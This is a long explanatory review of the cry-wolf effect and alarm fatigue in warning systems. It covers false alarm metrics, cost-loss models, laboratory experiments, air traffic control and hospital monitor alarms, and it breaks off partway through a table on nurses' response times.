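# The cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue in warning systems

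## What a false alarm is and why warning systems produce so many

A false alarm is a warning that no event follows, such as a tornado siren when no tornado comes. The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false alarms. The name comes from Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who repeatedly shouts that a wolf is among the sheep when there is none. The villagers stop coming to help, and when a wolf does arrive, they lose the flock. Alarm fatigue is a related problem in hospitals, control rooms and computer security teams, where people who hear very many alarms respond slowly or not at all because they distrust the alarms, are overloaded, or both.

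Many of the people who issue warnings believe that false alarms make the public less likely to respond to later warnings, as in the fable. *Crying Wolf*, from the Bushfire CRC, an Australian research centre on bushfires, describes "warning fatigue" as conventional wisdom, and notes that in 2010 the US National Weather Service was trying to cut false alarms because it expected them to make people complacent. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, recounts an earlier finding that emergency managers had not themselves lost confidence in warnings after false alarms but expected that the public would. Whether a false alarm lowers the response to the next warning, by how much, and for whom are empirical questions. The answers could easily differ between a nurse who hears hundreds of alarms a day and a family that has evacuated once in ten years.

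### Four outcomes and two ratios

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event it predicted. It is one of four possible outcomes for a warning system. The others are a hit, when the event follows a warning; a miss, when the event happens without a warning; and a correct silence, when there is neither a warning nor an event. People rarely notice correct silences.

One of the oldest data sets of this kind is still among the clearest. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began to forecast tornadoes twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, sets out his results:

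| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley claimed an accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%, and the table gives 96.6%. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% accurate. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure for rare events because correct forecasts that nothing will happen far outnumber all other outcomes.

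The 72 false alarms can be divided by two different totals. The false alarm *ratio* is the share of warnings that were false. Finley gave 100 warnings, so his ratio was 72%, and this is how often a farmer who heard a warning would find it false. The false alarm *rate* is the share of occasions without a tornado on which he warned anyway, which was 2.6% of 2,752.

Specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. In *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), Barnes and colleagues corrected their own model of warning accuracy, where they had written "rate" but meant "ratio". They also surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles with these terms used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. A reported "false alarm rate of 75%" therefore can't be interpreted reliably without checking the denominator.

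### The threshold

Warning systems work from uncertain evidence, so someone has to set a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before a warning goes out. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both false alarms and missed events requires better evidence, for example from a sharper radar or a better model of storms.

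Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, applied this distinction to thirty-one years of American tornado warnings. Between 1986 and the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance rose from about a quarter to about two thirds, while the false alarm ratio slowly fell. Changing the threshold alone can't improve both, so the forecasts must have improved. In 2012 the Weather Service shortened its default warning period and apparently put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The false alarm ratio dropped, but so did the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% from 2013 to 2016. Most of the lost warnings were for weak tornadoes, so the loss was less serious than it first looks.

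### Why most alarms are false when the danger is rare

How many alarms are true depends on the quality of the system and also on the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs among all the occasions watched. Write p for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is then

p·h / (p·h + (1−p)·f)

The top line counts the hits, and the bottom line counts all the alarms, true and false together.

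Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if the event it detects is rare. Suppose a system has a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and the event happens on one in 1,000 occasions. Over 100,000 occasions, the system will detect 99 of the 100 events. It will also sound on 1% of the 99,900 occasions without an event, which is 999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, will be true.

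A perfect hit rate would hardly help, since it would add only one true alarm to the 99. Cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten, to 0.1%, would raise the share of true alarms to about half. The share would also rise to about half if the danger were ten times more common and the system stayed the same. If the danger were ten times rarer, about 1% of alarms would be true. How far people can trust an alarm from the same device therefore depends on how common the danger is where they use it.

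*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies this reasoning to devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers can build detectors with high hit rates and low false alarm rates, but crashes are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings will precede a collision.

Silence, by contrast, is almost always correct. In the worked example, the system stays silent 98,902 times and is wrong once. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that a falling base rate makes alarms less believable and silences more believable. They add that operators can learn from experience roughly how often an alarm or a silence turns out to be right, but cannot observe the system's technical hit rate and false alarm rate. Psychologists therefore distinguish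 compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when there is no warning. The cry-wolf effect is mainly a claim about compliance.

### When it is right to act on an alarm that is probably false

Whether it is acceptable for 91% of a system's alarms to be false depends on the stakes. Suppose acting on a warning costs C and prevents a loss L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p·L on average, while acting costs C whether or not the event happens. Acting therefore costs less on average whenever p is greater than C/L, which meteorologists call the cost-loss rule.

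Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the fable. Responding to an alarm takes six villagers an hour each at $10 an hour, and a wolf attack would lose them three sheep at $200 each, so the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 60/600, or 0.1. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If the chance were only about 10% each time he shouted, 90% of his alarms would be false and he would still be doing his job properly. In practice he would sometimes have stronger evidence. If every probability from 0 to 100% came up equally often, a 10% threshold would give a false alarm ratio of 45%. The villagers stopped responding when about two in three alarms had been false, which was too soon at these prices.

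Forecasters sometimes accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer events. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a miss are so serious that deliberate overforecasting may be justified. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, PrepareCenter's briefing note on public warnings, compares a sound warning to fire insurance, since buying insurance was not a mistake just because the house never burned.

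But the cost-loss rule assumes that villagers who ran up the hill for nothing on Monday will run just as fast on Thursday. This assumption is central to the subject, because if it is wrong, each false alarm also adds to the harm from the next real event.

Roulston and Smith added the cry-wolf effect to the cost-loss model by making compliance depend on the warning threshold. In their version, the fraction of people who act equals the threshold raised to a power λ, which measures the strength of the effect. If λ is 0, everyone always acts. With a 10% threshold, compliance is 63% if λ is 0.2 and 10% if λ is 1. In the simplest case, λ is 1, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss. The best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the plain cost-loss rule would set it close to zero. The UK Met Office was using a threshold of 60%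 for its early warnings of severe weather.

This argument for holding warnings back until the evidence is strong is weaker in the more realistic version of the same model, where confident forecasts are rarer than doubtful ones. Raising the threshold helps most when confident forecasts are still fairly common and false alarms put people off only mildly. With C/L at 0.01 and λ around 0.2, moving the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half. For rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, the saving is under 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are too rare for the forecaster to gain much by waiting for them. Extreme events tend to fall in this part of the model.

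Roulston and Smith assumed a range of values for λ rather than measuring it, and they called the real relationship poorly understood. Much of the research on the cry-wolf effect amounts to estimating λ for one population and one kind of alarm at a time.

They advised forecasters to publish probabilities and leave the decision to the user. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested a similar approach in a laboratory game. Students chose 100 times between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of loss for each round, and others saw only advice to pay or to take the risk. Advice alone was more vulnerable to a cry-wolf effect, and probabilities did better at moving players away from their default choice when the odds favored switching. However, the average probability of loss in the game was 50%, far higher than that of a dam failure.

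### Distrust, overload and reasoned neglect

A single number like λ also hides the reasons why people stop responding. At least three get run together.

Distrust, the response described in the fable, develops when people learn from false alarms that the source is unreliable and believe the next warning less. A handful of false alarms is enough to cause it. Overload occurs when people get more alarms than they can attend to, so they leave some unanswered, even if every alarm is true. In reasoned neglect, a person has a fair idea of how often the alarm is right and decides that responding isn't worth the trouble.

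The research literature does not always distinguish between these. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) complained that "alert fatigue" in medical software was poorly defined, and split it into cognitive overload and desensitization from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Reasoned neglect does not quite fit either category, but it does appear in interviews with hospital staff. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts in the records system were not effective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

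All three look the same to an observer, who sees only that an alarm sounded and nobody responded. Manzey and colleagues note that a rational operator who cannot check alarms would respond either to all of them or to none, depending on whether the share of true ones exceeds the operator's threshold for acting. (Many real operators instead respond to roughly the share they believe to be true, which is called probability matching.) If one alarm in ten is true and a response costs more than a tenth of the loss it would prevent, ignoring them all is the correct policy, even though an observer who counted the ignored alarms would report severe fatigue.

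The remedies differ too. Explaining why the last warning failed might repair distrust, but it doesn't help a nurse who has forty alarms waiting. Overload calls for fewer alarms, including fewer true ones. Reasoned neglect should end when the signal becomes more reliable or responding takes less effort, and lecturing people about vigilance changes neither.

The traditional moral of the fable, that nobody believes a liar even when he tells the truth, is an example of reasoned neglect. If the boy shouts as often without a wolf as with one, then h equals f, and the formula for the share of true alarms reduces to p, the base rate. His shout carries no information, and the villagers are right to ignore it. Finley's warnings did carry information. There was a tornado on about 1.8% of his forecasting occasions, but after one of his warnings the figure was 28%, some fifteen times higher. A farmer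 who ignored Finley because most of his warnings were false would have lost a good deal of information.

### "False" has degrees

So far every warning has been either true or false. Barnes and colleagues objected to this in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), the paper that they later had to correct. In their model the outcomes of a warning shade into one another, and between the warning that events bear out and the one that nothing follows they place the close call, where the danger was real but mostly passed people by. Near miss is another name for it: a real danger that came close but did no harm to the person warned. (PrepareCenter keeps "near miss" for events that came *without* a warning, and also reports that the public varies widely in what it understands by a false alarm.)

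Forecasters regularly face this problem. CAWCR describes a model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard scores would rate the forecast as poor, though it could be very useful to someone writing a public warning. Hits are also a matter of degree. Brooks and Correia found that from 2012 to 2016, the first warning for about 12% of tornadoes came when they were already on the ground. The Weather Service officially counted such cases as hits until October 2007.

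The cry-wolf effect depends on how the people who received a warning judge it. Someone who saw the next street under water may feel that the flood warning was right, while a neighbour who packed the car and then saw only drizzle may feel that it was a false alarm. The false alarm ratio that people perceive can therefore differ from the official one.

### Why studies of the same effect disagree

Researchers who set out to measure the effect have measured quite different things, and some of their disagreement follows from that.

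Some studies ask people what they think or would do. Barnes analyzed mailed questionnaires from 419 residents of flood plains in Denver. Of these, 78% wanted more warnings even if that meant more false alarms or close calls, and 77% said one or two such events would not reduce their confidence in the next warning. Among those over 75, 93% wanted more warnings, compared with 67% of those between 18 and 35. Barnes took the results as strong evidence that the conventional wisdom needs another look, but the evidence is weaker than that. Only about one in six of the people approached replied, and people who answer a survey on flood warnings probably take such warnings seriously. The questions also asked about false alarms and close calls together. And, as Barnes acknowledged, people may not do what they say they would.

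Other studies measure behavior. Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. They recorded whether each alert was true and whether an aircraft changed course. Such data avoid the risk that people will describe their own behavior too favorably. But radar tracks don't reveal whether a controller left an aircraft on its course for a good reason or because they had stopped paying attention to alerts.

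A few researchers compare casualties between places where false alarms are common and places where they are rare. Warnings exist to prevent deaths, and death counts are not subject to survey bias. But death counts also depend on how strong the storm was, what the houses were made of and whether people were asleep, so researchers have to separate these factors from the effect of earlier false alarms.

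## Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms

Laboratory experimenters can set how many alarms are false, randomly assign people to reliable or unreliable alarms, and record what they do. This removes most of the problems that make surveys and casualty counts hard to interpret, but it creates new ones because the danger is imaginary and the alarms usually come every few seconds.

The usual starting point is *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984), a book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and later threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less. People can still act on a warning that frightens them less, however, just as someone can be calmer at the second fire alarm of the week and still leave the building. Later experimenters mostly measured how often or how quickly people responded to alarms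 while doing a task.

### Probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) exposed people to alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. As Manzey and colleagues describe the results, most participants' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were true, a pattern called probability matching. Only about 10% responded to every alarm when 75% were true or to none when 25% were.

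Matching wastes effort, although it sounds like a sensible compromise. Suppose that 30 of 100 alarms are true and nobody can tell which. A person who matches will respond to 30 alarms, chosen more or less at random, and on average only 9 will be true. The table compares this with responding always or never. The last column is based on an assumed cost of 1 unit per response, which prevents any loss, and 10 units per unanswered true alarm.

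| Strategy | True alarms answered | False alarms answered | Correct decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to all 100 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Respond to none | 0 | 0 | 70 | 300 |
| Respond to 30 at random | 9 | 21 | 58 | 240 |

If all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to ignore every alarm, which produces 70 correct decisions, 12 more than matching. If missing an event is ten times as bad as responding to a false alarm, the best policy is to respond every time, and the errors from matching do more than twice as much total harm. Matching does worse in both cases because it amounts to choosing at random which alarms to answer. The expected result is a weighted average of always responding and always ignoring, which can't beat the better of the two.

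Response speed may not follow the same gradual pattern. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people responded quickly as long as at least 39% of the alarms were true. At 25%, the lowest share tested, they were clearly slower.

### What changes when people can check an alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students. Each student played an operator in a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where an alarm system showed a red light for products it classified as bad and a green light for those it classified as good. The student had five seconds to send each container back for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, and points were worth money.

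All participants used the same alarm system, which caught 80% of the bad containers and also flagged 40% of the good ones. The experimenters varied only the base rate of bad containers, from 5% to 81%, which raised the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. Participants practiced with a buzzer that marked their mistakes and then saw a table of the system's actual hits, misses and false alarms, so they did not have to guess how reliable the alarms were.

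In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. When 10% of alarms were true, students responded to about 16% of them by the second half of the session. When 70% or 90% were true, they responded to nearly all of them. Most individuals did not match their response rate to the share of true alarms, although the group averages look like this kind of probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half of the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all.

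Even the 16 who mixed their responses mostly responded more often than matching would predict. They answered 20% of alarms when 10% were true, and 66% when half were true. When 30% were true, they answered 47%, but only five people contributed to this figure, so the statistical test had little power to distinguish it from 30%. When 30% of alarms are true, ignoring 100 alarms earns 80 points on average under the scoring rule, exact matching earns 32, and responding to 47 at random earns about 5. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these participants were reluctant to do nothing while an alarm was showing.

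The people who ignored nearly every alarm are harder to criticize. They knew the odds, the two kinds of error carried equal penalties, and ignoring alarms left more time for the arithmetic, on which the groups with unreliable alarms did somewhat better. This is reasoned neglect, as described in the previous section. The same habit would be disastrous in a real chemical plant, where a missed fault can do far more harm than an unnecessary check, but the experiment gave people no incentive to act as if they were in one.

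In the second experiment, eighty new students could press a button to see a heat image of the container before deciding. The image always gave the right answer, but checking it took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, nobody ignored more than 90% of them, and only two people ignored more than half in the later part of the session. Most people checked nearly every alarm, even when nine in ten checks showed that nothing was wrong.

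As a result, people with unreliable alarms made better decisions than people with reliable ones. They judged about 98% of alarms correctly when only 10% were true, and about 87% when 90% were true, because participants with reliable alarms often skipped the check and accepted an occasional mistake. Participants accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one, although either mistake lost them two points. Manzey and colleagues had instead expected people to check most when half of the alarms were true, because uncertainty is greatest then. Checking also reduced the number of chemical orders people completed, to an average of about 61 in the three groups with the least reliable alarms, compared with 75 when checking was impossible.

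Nearly doubling the time each check took, to about 14 seconds, made little difference, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a third task, exchanging coolant in a set of tanks, had a larger effect. Participants for whom only 10% of alarms were true then ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored over 90%. Those for whom 30% were true still checked most of them. Being busy therefore brought the cry-wolf effect back, but only for the least reliable alarms. Overload and distrust are in principle separate causes of alarm fatigue, but here they worked together, because the extra task made people limit their checks and they saved effort on the alarms least likely to be true.

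These results suggest that the ability to check an alarm matters at least as much as the false alarm ratio. When alarms are mostly false and operators can't check them, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to respond every time if a miss would be catastrophic. Pilots already have such orders for alerts from the collision-avoidance system in airliners. However, the check in these experiments was always right, while real operators often check one doubtful instrument against another. The experiments don't show how good the second instrument must be.

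### Whether false alarms also make people distrust silence

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer argued that compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent) are largely independent, with false alarms reducing compliance and misses reducing reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) challenged this with evidence that false alarms reduce both. The dispute matters for setting alarm thresholds because, on Meyer's account, users of a system with many false alarms can still get on with other work while it is quiet. If Dixon and colleagues are right, users start watching the raw data during quiet periods too, and the system no longer saves them much attention.

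Manzey and colleagues agreed with Meyer. When checking was impossible, participants took no action on at least 90% of green lights in all three groups where green was right 86% of the time or more, even though the share of true alarms in those groups ranged from 10% to 50%. Misses did affect reliance. In the group where a green light was right only 41% of the time, two of ten people treated almost every green light as an alarm. When checking was possible, a small drop in accuracy was enough to reduce reliance. As the accuracy of green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share that participants checked rose from about zero to about 40%.

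But this is a weak test of whether false alarms reduce reliance. Because the experimenters varied only the base rate, the groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights. If false alarms did reduce reliance somewhat, the more trustworthy green lights could have hidden the effect. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to answer this question.

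Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, varied false alarms and missed alarms in separate groups. They recruited 2,000 UK residents online and took them through ten imaginary seasons. In each season, participants had 500 points and would lose them all if the climate turned extreme. They saw a forecast probability, which came with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and then said how much they would pay for full protection. This gives a finer measure than a yes-or-no response because it can capture partial belief in a warning.

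For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate probabilities, another got probabilities that often overstated the risk, and a third got probabilities that often understated it. About 58% of the warnings in the overstating group were false, compared with about 25% in the accurate group. In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate forecast without being told so. The average offers in that season were:

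| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Offer after a warning | Offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many misses | 349 | 202 |

False alarms lowered the response to a warning by 25 points, or about 8%, but had no effect when there was no warning. Misses raised spending with or without a warning. The effect of false alarms fits Meyer's account, but the effect of misses doesn't, because under that account misses should not affect compliance. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues suggest that false alarms made people doubt only the warning, while misses made them think the forecast probabilities were too low in general.

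Participants in the false-alarm group saw only one or two seasons without a warning on average, and most of those turned out to be extreme. They therefore had some reason to distrust the absence of a warning as well, but few chances to learn this. The experiment may have found no effect on reliance only because nine seasons were too few.

A drop of 25 points is a real cry-wolf effect, but it is much smaller than the inaccuracy of the forecasts justified. In the accurate group, the true risk after a warning averaged about 73%, so protection was worth about 363 points to someone who cared only about the average outcome. In the false-alarm group, the risk averaged about 44%, so protection was worth about 218 points. Someone who fully accounted for the false alarms would have cut their offer by around 145 points. Participants had only nine seasons to learn from and no reason to do the arithmetic,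 so they could not be expected to adjust fully.

The effect also lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as those in the three seasons just before it, while recent misses affected it more than earlier ones. If this holds outside the experiment, people may take time to regain trust in a warning service after its forecasts improve.

### Fewer false alarms or a stated probability

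Roulston and Smith's model left forecasters with two possible remedies for the cry-wolf effect, which were to wait for stronger evidence before warning or to publish the probability and let people decide. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared them directly. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted brought a $5,000 penalty if the temperature dropped to freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended for or against salt each night. The experimenters gave different groups an aid with a different threshold, and there were 18 freezing nights in all:

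| Threshold for recommending salt | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% removed almost three quarters of the recommendations but lowered the false alarm ratio only from 68% to 53%. The chance of freezing never exceeded 51% on any night in the game, so most recommendations were bound to be false wherever the threshold was set. The drawback of the higher threshold was that the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

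Trust fell as false alarms became more frequent, but it was low at every threshold. On a scale from 1 to 6, it averaged 2.8 with the 40% threshold and 2.3 with the 10% threshold. The experimenters measured compliance by comparing how often people made the choice the aid recommended with how often people without an aid made the same choice. Advice raised agreement by about 16% with the 20% and 30% thresholds, but by only 5% with the 10% threshold and not at all with the 40% threshold, where trust was highest. People apparently liked an aid that rarely bothered them, but did not rely on it more.

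PR Newswire's press release about the study, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, reports that LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier evidence from a controlled experiment of a significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions, and that they called the effect moderate. The claim is based on a comparison of the 10% and 20% thresholds, where nine additional false alarms made people less likely to follow the advice. Part of the reduction could be good judgment, since the additional recommendations came on nights when salting wasn't worth the money. But people's decisions also got worse, which wouldn't have happened if they had ignored only the additional recommendations and followed the rest as before.

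The experiment is more useful for comparing two remedies, reducing false alarms and stating the probability of freezing. The experimenters scored each night's choice by its expected cost, whether or not the roads then froze. People who had no aid averaged $1,084 a night, and so did people whose aid used the 10% threshold and gave no probability, so its advice saved them nothing. The average was $1,050 with the 20% threshold and $1,033 with the 30% threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. When the aid kept the 20% threshold but stated the probability next to its advice, the average fell to $991 and people's choices agreed with the advice more often. Following the aid exactly would have cost $920. LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference, while a stated probability improved both compliance and decisions.

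A probability may help because firm advice claims more certainty than the forecaster has. "Salt the roads" looks wrong the next morning if the roads didn't freeze, whereas a 30% chance of freezing doesn't. Bolton and Katok's game, in which students chose between a fixed cost and a risky loss, gives this explanation some support. Unless the forecast indicated otherwise, the best choice was to take the risk when the cost was 75 tokens and to pay when it was 25. When the forecast called for leaving this default, players in the high-cost game did so 62% of the time on advice alone and 88% of the time with a probability. In the low-cost game, the figures were 68% and 94%. When the forecast supported the default, advice worked slightly better than probabilities.

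Wrong forecasts made players less willing to follow forecasts that favored leaving the default, but not those that supported it. Bolton and Katok interpret this as people losing faith in a forecast and going back to what they would have done without one. They estimate that each additional wrong forecast lowered a player's odds of making a justified switch by about 5% when a probability was available and by about 9% when players had only advice. Practice raised those odds, so players did not steadily move toward ignoring all forecasts. The count of wrong forecasts includes both false alarms and misses, in which the forecast favored taking the risk and the loss then happened, so the results reflect the effect of wrong forecasts in general rather than false alarms in particular.

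Bolton and Katok also tried telling players how the advice was calculated. This slightly softened the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly increase the share of good decisions. People seem to need the probability for the specific case, not just a general assurance that the method is sound.

The online experiment on seasonal forecasts had a similar result. People who had seen many false alarms still offered more for protection when the forecast probability was higher, and their offers rose about as steeply as those of people who had seen accurate forecasts. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that the stated probability affected offers more than the history of false alarms did. This is encouraging and a little surprising, because the probabilities in the false-alarm group had been misleading for nine seasons.

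Probability forecasts are less effective when the danger is unlikely. In an earlier run of the salting game, students who saw a 17% to 23% chance of freezing salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice at those odds. They probably took 20% to mean "it won't happen". The dangers in all of these games were also common, averaging about a 30% chance in the salting game and 50% in the other two, so a forecaster who must persuade people to leave home over a 3% chance of disaster can't assume that giving the number will help. Combining the number with advice may be safer, and in Bolton and Katok's game the combination kept most of the benefit of each.

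### From students to air traffic controllers

The experiments differ from real warnings in ways that could exaggerate or understate the cry-wolf effect. Participants could win or lose only a few euros, pounds or dollars. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, a miss cost no more than a false alarm, so participants earned more by ignoring unreliable alarms. This probably exaggerated the effect. But responding took only one or two clicks. Someone who has to wake three children and drive inland has a much better reason to ignore a doubtful warning, so the experiments may understate the effect when responding takes more effort.

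Repetition is a more serious difference. A participant who handles 100 containers in 15 minutes and knows how each kind of light has performed can estimate the share of true alarms well. A household that gets two tornado warnings a year has too few to do this, and its response may depend on one vivid memory or on what the neighbors did. The laboratory results should therefore apply best to people who deal with alarms all day, and only loosely to public warnings.

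Most of the experiments also relied on students. This could matter less than it seems for the basic finding, since the effect appeared in Bolton and Katok's samples from two quite different universities and, in a mild form, among the 2,000 UK residents. However, none of these people had a professional's skills or responsibilities.

Wickens and colleagues studied how air traffic controllers responded to conflict alerts. A little under half of the alerts they examined were false, and the share varied between control centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as expected from the laboratory results. But the additional unanswered alerts were false, and controllers at those centers did not respond more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the false alerts had not produced a cry-wolf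 effect.

The centers may have differed in other ways, such as traffic or staffing, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Still, it agrees well with what students did when they had a button to check the alarm. Controllers constantly watch the aircraft on radar and can usually see whether an alert is justified, so they can leave a false one unanswered without distrusting the system in general.

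## Hospital monitors and alarm fatigue among nurses

A nurse who hears an alarm from another room often has to leave one patient and walk to another to check it, whereas an air traffic controller can check an alert by looking at the radar screen. On some wards, the nurse almost always finds nothing wrong. Students in the chemical plant experiments began to skip their checks under similar conditions, when they were busy and most of their alarms were false.

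### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor uses electrodes and other sensors attached to the patient to measure heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It produces three kinds of alarm. Parameter alarms go off when a measurement stays above or below a set limit for a few seconds. Arrhythmia alarms go off when software detects an abnormal rhythm in the heart's electrical signal. Technical alarms indicate a problem with the equipment, such as a loose electrode.

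Alarm limits start at default values that are the same for every adult in the unit. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists the defaults in the adult intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco. An alarm sounded if the heart rate fell below 50 or rose above 130 beats a minute, or if oxygen saturation fell below 90%. Unless a nurse adjusts the limits, a patient whose heart normally beats 48 times a minute will set off the alarm repeatedly. The hospital had also added a beep to several alarms that the manufacturer had set up as silent text messages, including the one for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can persist for days after the staff know about it.

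Movement causes many of the other alarms. Brushing one's teeth can disturb the electrical signal enough for the software to falsely detect a cardiac arrest, and that alarm continues until someone silences it. A poor signal can also cause the monitor to miss a real emergency. The monitor first displays a silent message about interference, and if the interference continues, it stops checking for abnormal rhythms, including fatal ones. It sounds an alarm when this happens, but to a busy nurse this is one more technical alarm among hundreds.

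### How many alarms there are and how few need action

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 patients in UCSF's 77 intensive care beds during March 2013, a total of 2,558,760. This figure is often quoted, but about 85% of the alarms were silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 were audible, which came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and 771 in one of its intensive care units.

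Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 of the UCSF arrhythmia alarms, comparing the signals from all seven electrode leads with blood pressure, oxygen readings and medical records, and judged 88.8% of them false. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, accuracy ranged from 3.3% for alarms for one kind of slow heart rhythm to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Even true alarms often required no treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

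Hospital researchers usually count nonactionable alarms, which call for no intervention whether or not the reading was correct. These can far outnumber false alarms. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), 95% of the heart rate alarms in a children's intensive care unit were correct, but only 1% needed action. A more accurate sensor would have done almost nothing to reduce these alarms, because the readings were already correct and the alarm limits were too narrow for sick children.

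*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covers studies published up to April 2015. The share of alarms that needed action ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, 20% to 36% on adult wards, and 3% to 13% in children's intensive care, and was 1% on a children's ward. Definitions varied too much between studies for the reviewers to combine the figures.

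### Whether nurses respond more slowly after many alarms

Bonafide and colleagues tested whether alarm fatigue exists in hospitals, because regulators had declared it a danger on little evidence. They worked at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in 2012 and 2013, in an intensive care unit for children with heart or lung failure and on a general medical ward. In each session, they used up to six small cameras to film the monitor, the child, and every door and window a nurse could look through. They recorded 40 sessions with 36 nurses, covering 210 hours and 5,070 alarms. A research assistant and then a physician reviewed nearly every alarm. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and either led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have but staff missed or misread it. By this definition, 87% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care and 99% of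 those on the ward were nonactionable.

The researchers timed responses only to alarms that could signal a threat to life and that went off when no clinician was in the room. The clock stopped when the nurse came in or looked through a door or window. Most of these alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". For each alarm, the researchers counted the nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours:

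| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous 2 hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within | Modeled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min |
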